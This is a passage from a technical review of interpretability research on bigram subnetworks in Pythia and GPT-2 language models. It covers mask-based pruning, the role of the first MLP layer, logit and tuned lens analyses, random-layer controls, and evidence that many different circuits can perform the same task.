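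The tenfold difference in $\lambda$ arises mostly because the penalty is divided by the size of the mask. With $\lambda = 10$ and 85 million masked weights, each of the smaller models has a penalty of 0.12 nats per million weights. Pythia 1B has about the same penalty, with $\lambda = 100$ and 805 million masked weights, and GPT-2 large has a penalty of 0.14. The sizes of the five selected subnetworks are fairly comparable because the searches used nearly the same penalty per weight.

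Even a tolerance of 0.04 allows a noticeably worse fit to the bigram model. The share of the variation in bigram surprisals that a subnetwork fails to account for is $1 - r^2$. In Pythia 1B, this is 2.6% for the denser subnetwork at $\lambda = 0$ and 8.0% for the selected subnetwork, or about three times as much. The selected subnetwork is still a good approximation to the bigram model.

### How well the subnetworks predict bigrams

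Every model that Chang and Bergen tested contained subnetworks with a high bigram surprisal correlation. The best *r* ranged from 0.961 in Pythia 70M to 0.987 in Pythia 1B and the retrained copy of GPT-2 small. These values are far above those for the complete models. Pythia 410M reached 0.983 and GPT-2 medium 0.985. The table also gives the selected subnetwork for the other five models.

| Model | λ | Active parameters | Share of masked weights | *r*, selected | *r*, best |
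|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 10 | 7,238,986 | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 100 | 1,378,087 | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 10 | 924,639 | 1.1% | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 904,866 | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 large | 100 | 727,556 | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.986 |

A subnetwork generates the kind of text one would expect from a bigram model. Given the opening "This is a sentence that", the Pythia 1B subnetwork produced phrases such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time". Nearly every pair of neighbouring words is ordinary English, but the phrase as a whole makes no sense.

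The smallest size and the highest correlation reported for a model can come from different subnetworks. Chang and Bergen state that bigram subnetworks can consist of less than 0.2% of a model's parameters and that they reach an *r* above 0.95. Both are true of the selected subnetwork in Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 large, the subnetwork with 0.10% of the masked weights has an *r* of 0.946, just below 0.95. The *r* of 0.987 for Pythia 1B comes from the search without a penalty. Such searches usually keep about half of the weights, which would be some 400 million in this model.

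Chang and Bergen found that the correlation levels off at roughly 10 million active parameters, regardless of the model's size. The bigram subnetwork is therefore a smaller fraction of a larger model, at about 12% of the masked weights in Pythia 160M and 1.2% in Pythia 1B. The natural explanation is that every model has to reproduce much the same bigram table, so the number of weights needed depends on the task rather than the model.

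The figure of 10 million is approximate because each curve is based on at most eight searches. Pythia 70M adds little support because it has only about 19 million masked weights, so a search that kept an arbitrary half of them would also end up near 10 million. The evidence comes from the larger models, where the correlation stops improving even though hundreds of millions more weights are available.

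Below the plateau, the size of the subnetwork depends on the model. With nearly the same penalty per weight, Pythia 160M keeps five times as many weights as Pythia 1B. It also keeps eight times as many as GPT-2 small, although those two models have the same number of masked weights. A likely reason is that Pythia 160M's embeddings are less useful for bigram prediction. With every layer removed, it did far worse than Pythia 1B or the retrained GPT-2 small, so its layers must contribute more to the prediction.

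Small differences in subnetwork size mean little. Lepori and colleagues ran each of their searches three times on the same model with the same settings, and the sizes sometimes varied by a factor of two. In one BERT-Small model, three masks for detecting a singular subject kept 328,484, 720,899 and 323,764 weights. The gap between GPT-2 large and GPT-2 small in the table is well within that range, but the eightfold gap between Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small exceeds it.

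### What the weight counts leave out

The percentages refer only to the weights that the mask covers. The embedding and unembedding matrices stay intact, and in Pythia 1B they contain about 206 million values. Running the subnetwork requires these matrices as well as the 1.38 million active parameters, for a total of about 208 million, or a fifth of the model.

The subnetwork can be small because the two matrices already contain much of the bigram information, and the active parameters supply what is missing between them. In Pythia 1B they raise *r* from 0.628 to 0.959. The linear map that Chang and Bergen fitted between the same matrices, with 4.2 million freely chosen entries, reached 0.936. So the 1.38 million active parameters are enough to connect the two trained matrices, but they could not store the bigram statistics of English by themselves.

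The count also appears to exclude biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a weight matrix. The mask for Pythia 1B has 805,306,368 entries, which is exactly the number of entries in the weight matrices of its 16 layers, so it has none for the model's roughly 295,000 biases. Lepori and colleagues left biases untouched in their experiments, and the same is probably true here. Biases do not depend on the current token, so they cannot distinguish "New" from "Old" by themselves. But they could make common words more likely everywhere, which would improve both the loss and the correlation.

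Half of a model's weights survive the searches with $\lambda = 0$, but this doesn't show that bigram prediction needs half of them. Chang and Bergen explain that most weights are under no significant pressure to be kept or deleted. For example, a weight may write to a part of the residual stream that only deleted weights would read. Keeping or deleting it doesn't change the output, so its trainable number drifts slightly above or below zero.

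Sharpening then pushes the mask values close to 0 or 1, even where this drift has moved a weight's trainable number only slightly from zero. After 10,000 steps, a weight whose number is 0.0002 has a mask value of 0.99, and one at −0.0002 has a mask value of 0.01. The final mask values are therefore as extreme for weights that ended on one side of zero by chance as for essential weights. With no penalty, about half of the irrelevant weights end on each side. Even a small penalty removes this balance, because it lowers the number of every weight that does not help reduce the cross-entropy.

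The penalty is also why Chang and Bergen call their subnetworks minimal, meaning free of irrelevant weights. That is reasonable for the sparse ones, but they may not be the smallest possible. The rule chooses among eight values of $\lambda$, and a value between 100 and 500 might have given a smaller subnetwork of Pythia 1B that still met the cut-off. The mask's starting value may also matter. Chang and Bergen always started at 0, and Savarese and colleagues found that the starting value strongly affected how many weights remained in image classifiers. Chang and Bergen do not claim that their subnetworks are unique, and other weights in the same model might also reproduce the bigram predictions.

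### Masking connections instead of weights

Masks can also apply to larger pieces of the model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) adapts gradient-based pruning to edges, the connections through which one component receives another's output. A later component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Deleting an edge removes one of those terms but leaves the components themselves intact.

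Both methods train all the mask values together, which matters because the usefulness of one piece often depends on which others remain. A faster alternative uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance separately. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* argues that these estimates ignore this dependence and are often unfaithful to the full model.

Edges are a coarse unit for studying bigram prediction. The first MLP layer, which contains the largest share of the active parameters, has 33.6 million weights in Pythia 1B. An edge mask can connect or disconnect that layer, but it cannot show that a small fraction of its weights is enough. However, an edge mask does produce a wiring diagram. If it kept only the edges from the embedding to the first MLP layer and from there to the unembedding, a reader could see that no information from earlier tokens reaches the output. A reader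 cannot inspect a list of 1.38 million scattered weights this way, and finding out what they compute takes further experiments on the subnetwork.

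## What the first MLP layer does to the current token

The Pythia 1B bigram subnetwork has 1.38 million weights spread over 16 layers, with more in the first MLP layer than in any other layer. Chang and Bergen report the same pattern in Pythia 160M and the retrained GPT-2 small. The first MLP layer is a plausible place for bigram computation because it is the earliest point at which the network can apply a flexible non-linear function to the current token, and every later layer can use what it adds to the residual stream.

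### Where the weights lie

In Pythia 1B, MLP layers hold 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights and attention layers hold 17.9%. Part of this gap arises because MLP layers contain two thirds of all the weights that the mask covers. The mask keeps about one MLP weight in 475 and one attention weight in 1,090, so it keeps MLP weights at a little over twice the rate. The first MLP layer's lead over the other fifteen stands out more. Chang and Bergen show the shares of single layers as shades on a heat map and describe the first layer's share as a plurality, which could be well short of half.

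The attention weights are harder to explain, since a bigram prediction depends only on the current token. Value and output matrices, which determine what a head writes, hold 11.6% of the subnetwork, and query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, hold 6.3%. Chang and Bergen suggest that the value and output matrices may store bigram information themselves, or that the subnetwork may need some attention weights to fit the model's general activation patterns. The query and key weights may also be needed to keep a head's attention on the current token so that the head can carry information about it. If a mask deleted all of these weights in one head, the head would (leaving biases aside) spread its attention evenly, and at the hundredth token of a text only 1% would fall on the current token.

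The first MLP layer has the largest share of the bigram subnetwork's weights at every checkpoint that Chang and Bergen examined, even checkpoint zero, when the model's weights are still random, though the subnetwork spreads to more layers late in training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the architecture and the next-token loss together favour the first layer, perhaps because gradients tend to be larger in early layers. The subnetwork's location is therefore weak evidence that training put a bigram table in the first layer, and better evidence has to come from what the layer does.

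### How one neuron favours a successor

An MLP layer consists of neurons, each with a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. A neuron compares its input weights with the vector at the current position. If the match is good, the neuron becomes active and adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. Let $x_t$ be the layer's normalised input for the current token $t$, $k_i$ and $c_i$ the input weights and bias of neuron $i$, $\phi$ the layer's non-linear function, $v_i$ the output vector and $u_b$ the unembedding vector of a possible next token $b$. The neuron's direct effect on the score of $b$ is

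$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_b = \frac{1}{s}\,\phi(k_i \cdot x_t + c_i)\,(u_b \cdot v_i)$$

Here the final layer normalisation divides the stream by $s$, and $u_b$ includes that normalisation's fixed gains. The middle term depends on the current token, and the last term on the next one. "Direct" means the formula leaves out whatever later layers do with the neuron's output.

Suppose a neuron responds to "New" with an activation of 2, $s$ is 1, and the products $u_b \cdot v_i$ for "York", "Zealand" and "ideas" are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The neuron then adds 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2 to the three scores. This raises "York" by 1.2 relative to "ideas", close to the 1.39 needed to match the counts in the first section. But it raises "Zealand" by 0.8 relative to "ideas", more than the 0.51 needed, so other neurons or the direct path must subtract the extra 0.29.

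Real layers must share the work in this way because they have far fewer neurons than the vocabulary has tokens. The first MLP layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons for about 50,000 tokens. The formula describes a complete neuron, but the bigram subnetwork may contain only parts of neurons. Each neuron in Pythia 1B has 4,096 input and output weights, so 1.38 million weights would make up 336 complete neurons or many more partial ones. The example shows how the layer could do the job, but Chang and Bergen did not analyze the subnetwork neuron by neuron, so the details of how it does so are unknown.

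### Parallel and sequential blocks

The formula gives a true bigram effect only if $x_t$ depends on nothing but the current token. Whether it does depends on how the model arranges its first block. Write $e$ for the token's embedding, $p$ for a position vector, $a$ for the output of the block's attention part, $N$ for layer normalisation and $m$ for the MLP function. The stream after the first block is

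$$\text{Pythia:}\quad h_1 = e + a + m\big(N(e)\big)$$

$$\text{GPT-2:}\quad h_1 = e + p + a + m\big(N(e + p + a)\big)$$

In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel. Both read the residual stream at the start of the block, and the block adds both results to the stream at the end. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream.

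Pythia's first MLP layer produces the same vector for "New" in every text and at every position. One could run the layer once for each token in the vocabulary and replace it with a table of the results without changing the model's output, apart from rounding. For Pythia 1B, the table would contain about 103 million numbers, three times as many as the layer has weights. Multiplying the table by the unembedding matrix would give the layer's direct contribution to every bigram score, except for the factor $s$, which still varies with context. The problem of splitting $m(e+a)$ into separate parts, which led Chen and colleagues to jet expansions, doesn't arise until the second layer.

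Such a table isn't possible for GPT-2. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) writes the model's starting vector as the sum of a token's row in one matrix and a position's row in another. With 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million combinations of token and position. The first block also runs attention before the MLP, so the MLP's input depends on earlier tokens too.

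In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. They found two heads in the first layer that attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. The first MLP layer's input at the second "John" can therefore already include the information that the name is a repeat.

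Researchers usually switch off the first attention layer to get a vector that depends only on the token. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, calls the first MLP layer's output with that attention layer off the token's "effective embedding". In Pythia, this output is exactly what the running model computes, but in GPT-2 it is an approximation.

### The first MLP layer as part of the embedding

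The idea of an effective embedding is part of a wider view of GPT-2, in which the first MLP layer acts more as a second half of the embedding than as a step in processing the text. On this view, later layers identify a token mainly from the first MLP layer's output for that token.

Wang and colleagues found early evidence of this, though they did not describe the layer in those terms. They measured how much higher GPT-2 small scores "Mary" than "John", which is 3.56 on average. Then they knocked out one MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with the layer's average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the layer has processed but keeps what all such sentences have in common. When they knocked out the first MLP layer, "John" scored higher than "Mary". Knocking out any other single MLP layer made little difference.

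The later MLP layers also matter. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them and kept the first, the difference fell to −1.1, about as bad as losing the first layer alone. The later layers can presumably compensate for the loss of one another, but not for the loss of the first.

*Copy Suppression* tests this more directly by subtracting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer adds its output, so later layers no longer receive it. Over 3,000 web documents, the model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. One likely reason is that GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so the raw embedding mostly predicts that the current token will repeat. The result may well differ in Pythia, whose embeddings are not tied.

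The effective embedding does not hold everything that later layers use. *Copy Suppression* studies a head in the eleventh of twelve layers that attends to particular earlier tokens. In the cases where the head mattered most, its attention to those tokens averaged 0.21, and keeping only the part of its input that lay along their effective embeddings cut that attention by a median of 0.09. The drop shrank to 0.06 with a fuller stand-in, made by passing each token through all the preceding layers while it attended only to itself and a marker at the start of the text. Part of what identifies a token at that depth therefore comes from other layers that process the token on its own, and another part comes from context.

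The newest evidence extends this view to Pythia. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a short period early in training when models wrongly prefer the repeated name, "John". They replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output for a matched sentence without the repetition, such as one where "Alice" replaces the second "John". During this period, the swap moved all five Pythia models they tested this way (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) towards the right answer.

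Because Pythia's first MLP layer depends only on the current token, its output can't show that a name is repeated. The swap therefore only replaces one name's vector with another's. The raw embedding of "John" stays in the residual stream, yet the prediction changes, so later layers must get the name at least partly from the first MLP layer.

Dahiya and Blondin also followed two independently trained copies of GPT-2 to the end of training. At that point, the same swap lowered the correct name's lead by 4.08 in one copy and 4.61 in the other. Replacing the attention head that most suppressed the wrong name lowered it by 1.93 and 1.51, respectively. In GPT-2, the swap may change the signal that a name has been repeated as well as the name itself, so its figures may combine two effects.

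The view has held up well as an approximation for GPT-2, but the evidence for Pythia comes from one task and early checkpoints. It doesn't establish that the layer makes bigram predictions in either model. The layer could produce a vector that lets later layers recognise "New" without raising the score of "York". Wang and colleagues took the residual stream just after the first MLP layer at the position of a name and passed it through the heads that copy names to the output. The same name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, so the vector still clearly identifies the current token, though it may also help predict the next one.

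### Token-triggered neurons in later layers

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found thousands of neurons in later layers that respond to single tokens, which suggests that the first MLP layer doesn't do all the single-token processing. They studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's output is either positive or exactly zero, which makes such neurons easy to count.

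They count a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it activates at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and the same words with a leading space. They searched the lower half of the 66-billion-parameter model and found 5,351 such neurons, roughly 0.5% of the neurons there.

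Voita and colleagues multiplied a detector's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see what the detector does. This gives $u_b \cdot v_i$ from the formula above for every $b$ at once. They found bigram predictions in single neurons. For example, a detector for "weather" in layer 5 raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", and one for "title" in layer 1 raises the score of "holder".

The lowest scores were less expected, since the "weather" detector pushes down "weather" itself. Over 80% of the detectors have output vectors that point away from their own triggers. Voita and colleagues take this as evidence that the model actively removes the current token from the stream rather than letting later additions bury it. But OPT, like GPT-2, has tied embeddings, so the detectors may just be cancelling the direct path's prediction that the current token will repeat.

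Detectors in different layers cover mostly different tokens. No layer of the largest model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble in which each layer handles its own part of the vocabulary. The jet expansions of OLMo 7B are consistent with this, since the path that promotes the "'t" of "don't" runs through MLP 9.

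Chang and Bergen remark that their results put the move to next-token predictions much earlier than Voita and colleagues suggest. The findings conflict less than that implies, because the two methods measure different things. Counting detectors shows where neurons respond to single tokens, even if each neuron contributes little to the output. The mask search looks for a small set of weights that is enough on its own, so it will tend to drop a detector in layer 10 if fewer weights in the first layer can do the same job. A large model could make a rough prediction for most tokens in its first layer and refine it for particular words in later layers.

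Model size may also matter. OPT models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer on, while in smaller ones the number rises with depth and then falls. Chang and Bergen's largest model has about a billion parameters. They did not search OPT for bigram subnetworks, and Voita and colleagues did not count detectors in Pythia or GPT-2, so neither study tests the other's result, and each result has so far been shown only for the models in which it was found.

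### The logit lens and the early switch

A first layer that raises the scores of likely successors should leave the residual stream looking more like a prediction of the next token. The logit lens is a simple way to check. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the stream after layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_\ell)\big)$$

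The logit lens gives a distribution over next tokens at each depth. The writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. According to Chang and Bergen, the post claimed that the first layer immediately turns the current token's embedding into a naive guess at the next token.

The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers, where this claim applies. An early layer may encode a prediction in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read. In the smallest GPT-Neo, informal tests with the lens produced very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. A later method, the tuned lens, avoids such failures by fitting a linear map for each layer, but the map can supply predictions that the layer did not make.

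Chang and Bergen therefore measured how much the stream would have to turn to match the current token or the prediction, without decoding any words from it. Their test has four steps:

1. Run the model on 128,000 tokens of web text and record the stream after the embedding and after every layer.
2. For each layer, use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to find the matrix that best maps the layer's vectors back to the embeddings of the current tokens.
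3. Find a second matrix that maps the same vectors forward to the final stream, just before unembedding.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of each matrix and take the median of their angles.

The eigenvalues of a real matrix are either real or come in complex pairs $a \pm bi$. An eigenvalue's size measures how much the matrix stretches its directions, and its angle, $\arctan(b/a)$, measures how far the matrix rotates them. For example, a matrix that rotates a plane by 30 degrees has eigenvalues with angles of plus and minus 30 degrees. Chang and Bergen ignore the stretching because doubling a feature's length without changing its direction preserves the information it carries. Ignoring sign, angles run from 0 to 180 degrees. For comparison, a large matrix of independent random numbers would have a median angle near 90 degrees.

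The table shows the median angle before and after the first layer for two of their cases.

| | To current token, before | To current token, after | To final output, before | To final output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, complete model | 0.0° | 56.2° | 70.5° | 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork | 0.0° | 47.0° | 68.5° | 34.5° |

In GPT-2 large, one of the 36 layers reduces the angle between the stream and the final output by 24 degrees. By this measure, the stream after that layer is already closer to the model's prediction than to the current token. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, one layer halves the angle to the output. The two rows can be compared for their pattern but not for the size of the changes, because the complete model's final stream encodes a prediction from the whole text, while the subnetwork's encodes an approximate bigram prediction.

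Chang and Bergen call the angle a loose measure of distance, and it can miss a good deal. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has only the eigenvalue 1, with an angle of zero, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (5, 1), which points 79 degrees away. The test also compares the stream before and after the whole first layer, so it can't separate the MLP part from attention. In the sparse subnetworks the MLP part is the more likely cause, given where the weights are. In the complete models, attention may account for some of the turn.

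As a control, Chang and Bergen drew random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each weight block as the bigram subnetwork, and these showed far less of the first-layer turn. The random subnetwork of Pythia 160M showed a little of it, probably because it keeps 8.5% of the weights, compared with 0.10% in GPT-2 large. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork reproduced the turn only weakly, but still much better than the random one.

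This control is weak because a random 0.10% of a model's weights barely changes the residual stream. Any subnetwork that predicts bigrams has to convert current-token vectors into next-token vectors somewhere. The first MLP layer has the largest share of the bigram subnetwork's weights, so much of this conversion probably happens there. A bigram subnetwork from an untrained model would be a stricter control, because its weights are also concentrated in that layer, but Chang and Bergen do not report the rotation test for one. The result for the complete models does not depend on any mask, so it better supports the 2020 claim.

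### Comparing layers by their covariances

Chang and Bergen ran a second test that needs no fitted map. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how strongly each pair of the stream's dimensions varies together from token to token. They dropped the single strongest direction, which is often an outlier that swamps the rest, and compared layers by the cosine similarity of their matrices:

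$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

In the full Pythia 1B, the embeddings have low similarity to the activations at every later layer, and neighbouring later layers form blocks with similar activations. The bigram subnetwork, with 0.17% of the weights, shows the same low similarity between the embeddings and later layers, and many of the same blocks. In the matched random subnetwork, nearly all the similarities are close to 1 because the activations hardly change between layers. In smaller models, where the matched subnetworks make up a larger fraction of the model, the random ones also partly reproduce the drop in similarity after the embeddings.

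The blocks are the more interesting part of this result because a bigram predictor has no obvious need to group its later layers as the complete model does, whereas it would have to move away from its embeddings at some layer. The comparison doesn't show which token predicts which. If a layer swapped the vectors for "York" and "Zealand" at every position where "New" occurred equally often with each, its covariance matrix would stay the same but half its predictions would change. Chang and Bergen also compare only the patterns of similarity between layers, and do not expect the subnetwork's covariances to equal the complete model's.

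A small experiment in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a paper from outside this line of work, partly supports this. It uses a model with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens. In the version with ordinary embeddings, words of similar form or meaning start out close together, and the first two layers rearrange them according to which tokens occur together and in what contexts. In another version, which builds each token's embedding from the bytes of its spelling, the first two layers keep the original arrangement. The early change may therefore depend on the kind of embedding, at least in a model this small and after so little training.

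## Checking that the search did not create the subnetwork

A search over hundreds of millions of weights could build a bigram predictor instead of finding one, even though mask training never changes a weight's value. Suppose matching the bigram table requires a connection of strength 0.70 between a feature of "New" and the score of "York". An untrained network might have five parallel routes between them, with random strengths of 0.31, −0.52, 0.44, 0.90 and −0.18. Keeping only the last two gives 0.72. With twenty routes, there are about a million combinations, and at least one is likely to have a sum very close to 0.70.

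A real mask is harder to fit because each weight affects many pairs of tokens, but a dense mask can also encode a lot of information. Without a sparsity penalty, the search keeps about half of Pythia 1B's 805 million masked weights. The choice of which weights to keep can encode up to 805 million bits, or about 24 bits for each of the 33 million more common pairs in the corpus that Barkeshli and his co-authors used. A mask that keeps only 1.38 million weights can encode at most about 15 million bits, less than half a bit per pair. No search comes near these upper limits, but they make a dense mask much more suspect than a sparse one.

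Chang and Bergen acknowledge in a footnote that one might consider their search too strong a probe. A probe is a small model trained to read information out of a larger one, and it is too strong if it can supply the answer on its own.

### Searching in untrained layers

As a check, Chang and Bergen ran the same search on untrained layers. They used completely random models, then random layers placed between a trained model's embedding and unembedding matrices. The table gives the bigram surprisal correlation of the best subnetwork in each case.

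| Model | Trained model | Random model | Random layers, trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

A completely random model contains no information about English, so everything its subnetwork gets right must come from the mask. The subnetworks from all three random models scored higher than the corresponding complete trained models, which scored between 0.632 and 0.690. Beating a complete model is therefore too easy a test for an extracted subnetwork. Part of the random models' correlation may come from word frequency alone, since a subnetwork can do fairly well by learning which words are common. Pythia 1B has the highest correlation of the three, and its mask covers more than nine times as many weights as the other two, as we would expect if the mask produces the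 correlation.

With trained embeddings, random layers do about as well as trained ones. Whether the layers are trained or random, the subnetwork leaves about 7% of the variation in bigram surprisals unexplained in Pythia 160M and a little under 3% in Pythia 1B. Only GPT-2 shows a clear advantage for trained layers, with 2.6% unexplained, compared with 5.1% for random layers.

Some subset of a trained model's weights can make bigram predictions on its own, but the same is true of a model whose layers have learned nothing. The subset's sufficiency is therefore little evidence of what training put into the layers. Chang and Bergen conclude that trained embeddings are much of the reason the search succeeds in trained models and not in random ones.

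They also argue that their subnetworks are not arbitrary sets of weights. One reason is that correlations are lower in random models, but most of this difference disappears when the random layers have trained embeddings. The other reasons are that the subnetworks reproduce features of the residual stream, that they overlap with optimal subnetworks, and that removing them greatly damages the full model. The argument depends heavily on these last three results, because a high correlation can't support it alone.

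### The missing sparse control

The figures in the table all come from searches with $\lambda = 0$, which did not favor small masks. They therefore do not show that random layers contain a subnetwork as sparse as the one with 0.17% of Pythia 1B's masked weights. Trained layers might hold a compact bigram computation that random layers can imitate only with hundreds of millions of weights.

Chang and Bergen ran sparse searches on models at checkpoint zero, before any training, and found lower correlations there. But those models also had random embeddings, so the comparison doesn't separate the layers' contribution from the embeddings'. The informative control would use random layers and trained embeddings, with $\lambda = 100$. They do not report this control, and nobody else appears to have published it.

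Running the search on random layers would take little compute, and repeating it from a few random starting points would show how much the result varies. The subnetwork's small size would be good evidence of learned bigram computation if random layers needed fifty million weights to reach an *r* of 0.959, but no evidence if they needed only about 1.38 million.

A fair control should also run the search on trained weights shuffled within each matrix. Trained and untrained weights differ in size, and a mask can delete weights but not enlarge them, so the search might fail on random layers only because their weights are too small. Shuffling removes the learned arrangement but keeps the sizes the same.

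### What random networks can do

The results with random layers fit earlier findings in image classifiers. In 2019, Zhou and co-authors found masks that made untrained networks classify images far better than chance. A year later, Ramanujan and co-authors found a subnetwork of a large random network that matched a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. Savarese and colleagues also found subnetworks in frozen random weights.

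Random transformers can also learn tasks with their layers left intact. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas trained only the input and output embeddings, and the models learned algorithmic tasks. They infer that a random transformer can already perform such a task, given a suitable encoding of its inputs and outputs. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a prompt alone can make a random transformer with one attention layer compute a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on those closest to the input.

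In each case, the mask, the embeddings or the prompt can be fitted to the target. In Chang and Bergen's control, unlike in Zhong and Andreas's experiment, the embeddings came from a model with different layers. They could not adapt to the random layers, so only the mask could be fitted to the target.

Zhong and Andreas also found that their solutions used low-dimensional subspaces rather than sparse subnetworks. If the same held for bigram prediction, random layers might predict bigrams only when most of their weights were present, and the result of the missing sparse control would favour Chang and Bergen. This is a guess based on a different kind of experiment.

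### The tuned lens and the linear map

Similar doubts apply to the tuned lens, which Belrose and co-authors introduced in 2023. It works like the logit lens but first applies a learned linear map $A_\ell$ to the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(A_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the final layer normalisation. The lens in effect replaces all the remaining layers with one matrix, which may itself create the prediction.

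Chang and Bergen tested how well a linear map works without the model's layers by applying one directly to the embeddings. They reused the map from their rotation test that takes the current token's embedding to the bigram subnetwork's final vector. The map raised *r* from 0.305 to 0.615 in Pythia 160M, from 0.628 to 0.936 in Pythia 1B, and from 0.680 to 0.921 in the retrained GPT-2 small.

A tuned lens on Pythia 1B's first layer scores 0.936, but a linear map can get the same score from the embeddings, before any layer has run. The score therefore doesn't show that the layer made a bigram prediction. If a model had only 768 tokens, with linearly independent embeddings of 768 numbers each, a linear map could send each embedding to any chosen vector, so the lens could produce a perfect bigram table even from random embeddings. With 50,000 tokens the map has far less freedom, so the high scores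 do reflect information in the trained embeddings, though they don't show that the model ever uses it in that form.

Pythia 160M is the more worrying case for the mask search. There the linear map reached only 0.615, while a mask over random layers reached 0.965 with the same embeddings. The search must therefore have assembled a useful non-linear function out of random weights, not just a linear translation between two matrices that already held the answer. Some of the gap may arise because Chang and Bergen fitted the map to the subnetwork's vectors by least squares instead of training it directly on the bigram probabilities. A better linear map may exist, but it would have to be much better to close the gap.

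Chang and Bergen describe the logit lens as too weak in early layers, where it misses many predictions, and the tuned lens as possibly too strong. They add that "intermediate prediction" lacks a clear definition. They therefore say only that the first layer's turn towards the final output would fit the hypothesis that language models make intermediate bigram predictions in their early layers. The size of the turn offers a partial check on a strong probe, since a map that has to rotate the vectors a long way is probably doing computation that the model has not yet done.

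### One function, many subnetworks

Even if training did put bigram computation into the layers, the search may return only one of many subsets that can perform it. In the example at the start of this section, keeping the routes with strengths 0.31, −0.52 and 0.90 gives 0.69, which is as close to the target as 0.72. Two searches could find equally good subsets that share only one route.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found this on a larger scale in GPT-2. They used the task in which a model must complete a sentence with "Mary" and not the repeated "John", and trained masks over the edges between components, with removed edges set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty:

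$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set that the earlier circuit used, and $l_e$ is the trainable number that decides whether edge $e$ stays. The penalty discourages the search from reusing edges in $R$. This method produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both solved every example but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union.

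This overlap is about twice what chance would give, although Chen, Jin and colleagues call it close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in this scheme, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers also repeated the search 20 times from different random starting points, without the overlap penalty. The circuits had 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them, which is 0.3% of the edges that appeared in any of them. That is still far more agreement than chance would give, because 20 random sets of that size would almost never have even one edge in common. The researchers, however, take the result as evidence against a common core.

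Chen, Jin and colleagues intersected circuits from many runs and got down to 11 shared edges that were still enough to solve over 90% of the examples. Three of those edges were enough for 86.7%. They lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

Deleting any one of the three edges from the complete model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but deleting any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen, Jin and colleagues split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each group that used none of the three. So no single edge is essential, but "no common core" seems too strong a description of what they found.

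Their result also complicates the use of ablation to defend a subnetwork, because severe damage from removing one subset of a model does not rule out another that could do the same job. Removing either of the two large circuits from GPT-2 cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. Their search rewards circuits whose removal does damage, which partly explains the drop.

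Bigram prediction should allow fewer alternative circuits than picking one of two names. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove that different circuits can give the same answer when the correct option wins by some margin, because small differences in the scores then don't affect which option wins. A bigram target is a whole distribution, so almost any difference in the scores affects the loss. Another of their experiments, which used edge pruning, supports this. The lowest overlap between two circuits for the names task rose from 6.4% when the search only required the right answer to 34% when it required matching the model's full output distribution. Even at 34% overlap, though, two circuits differ in most of their edges.

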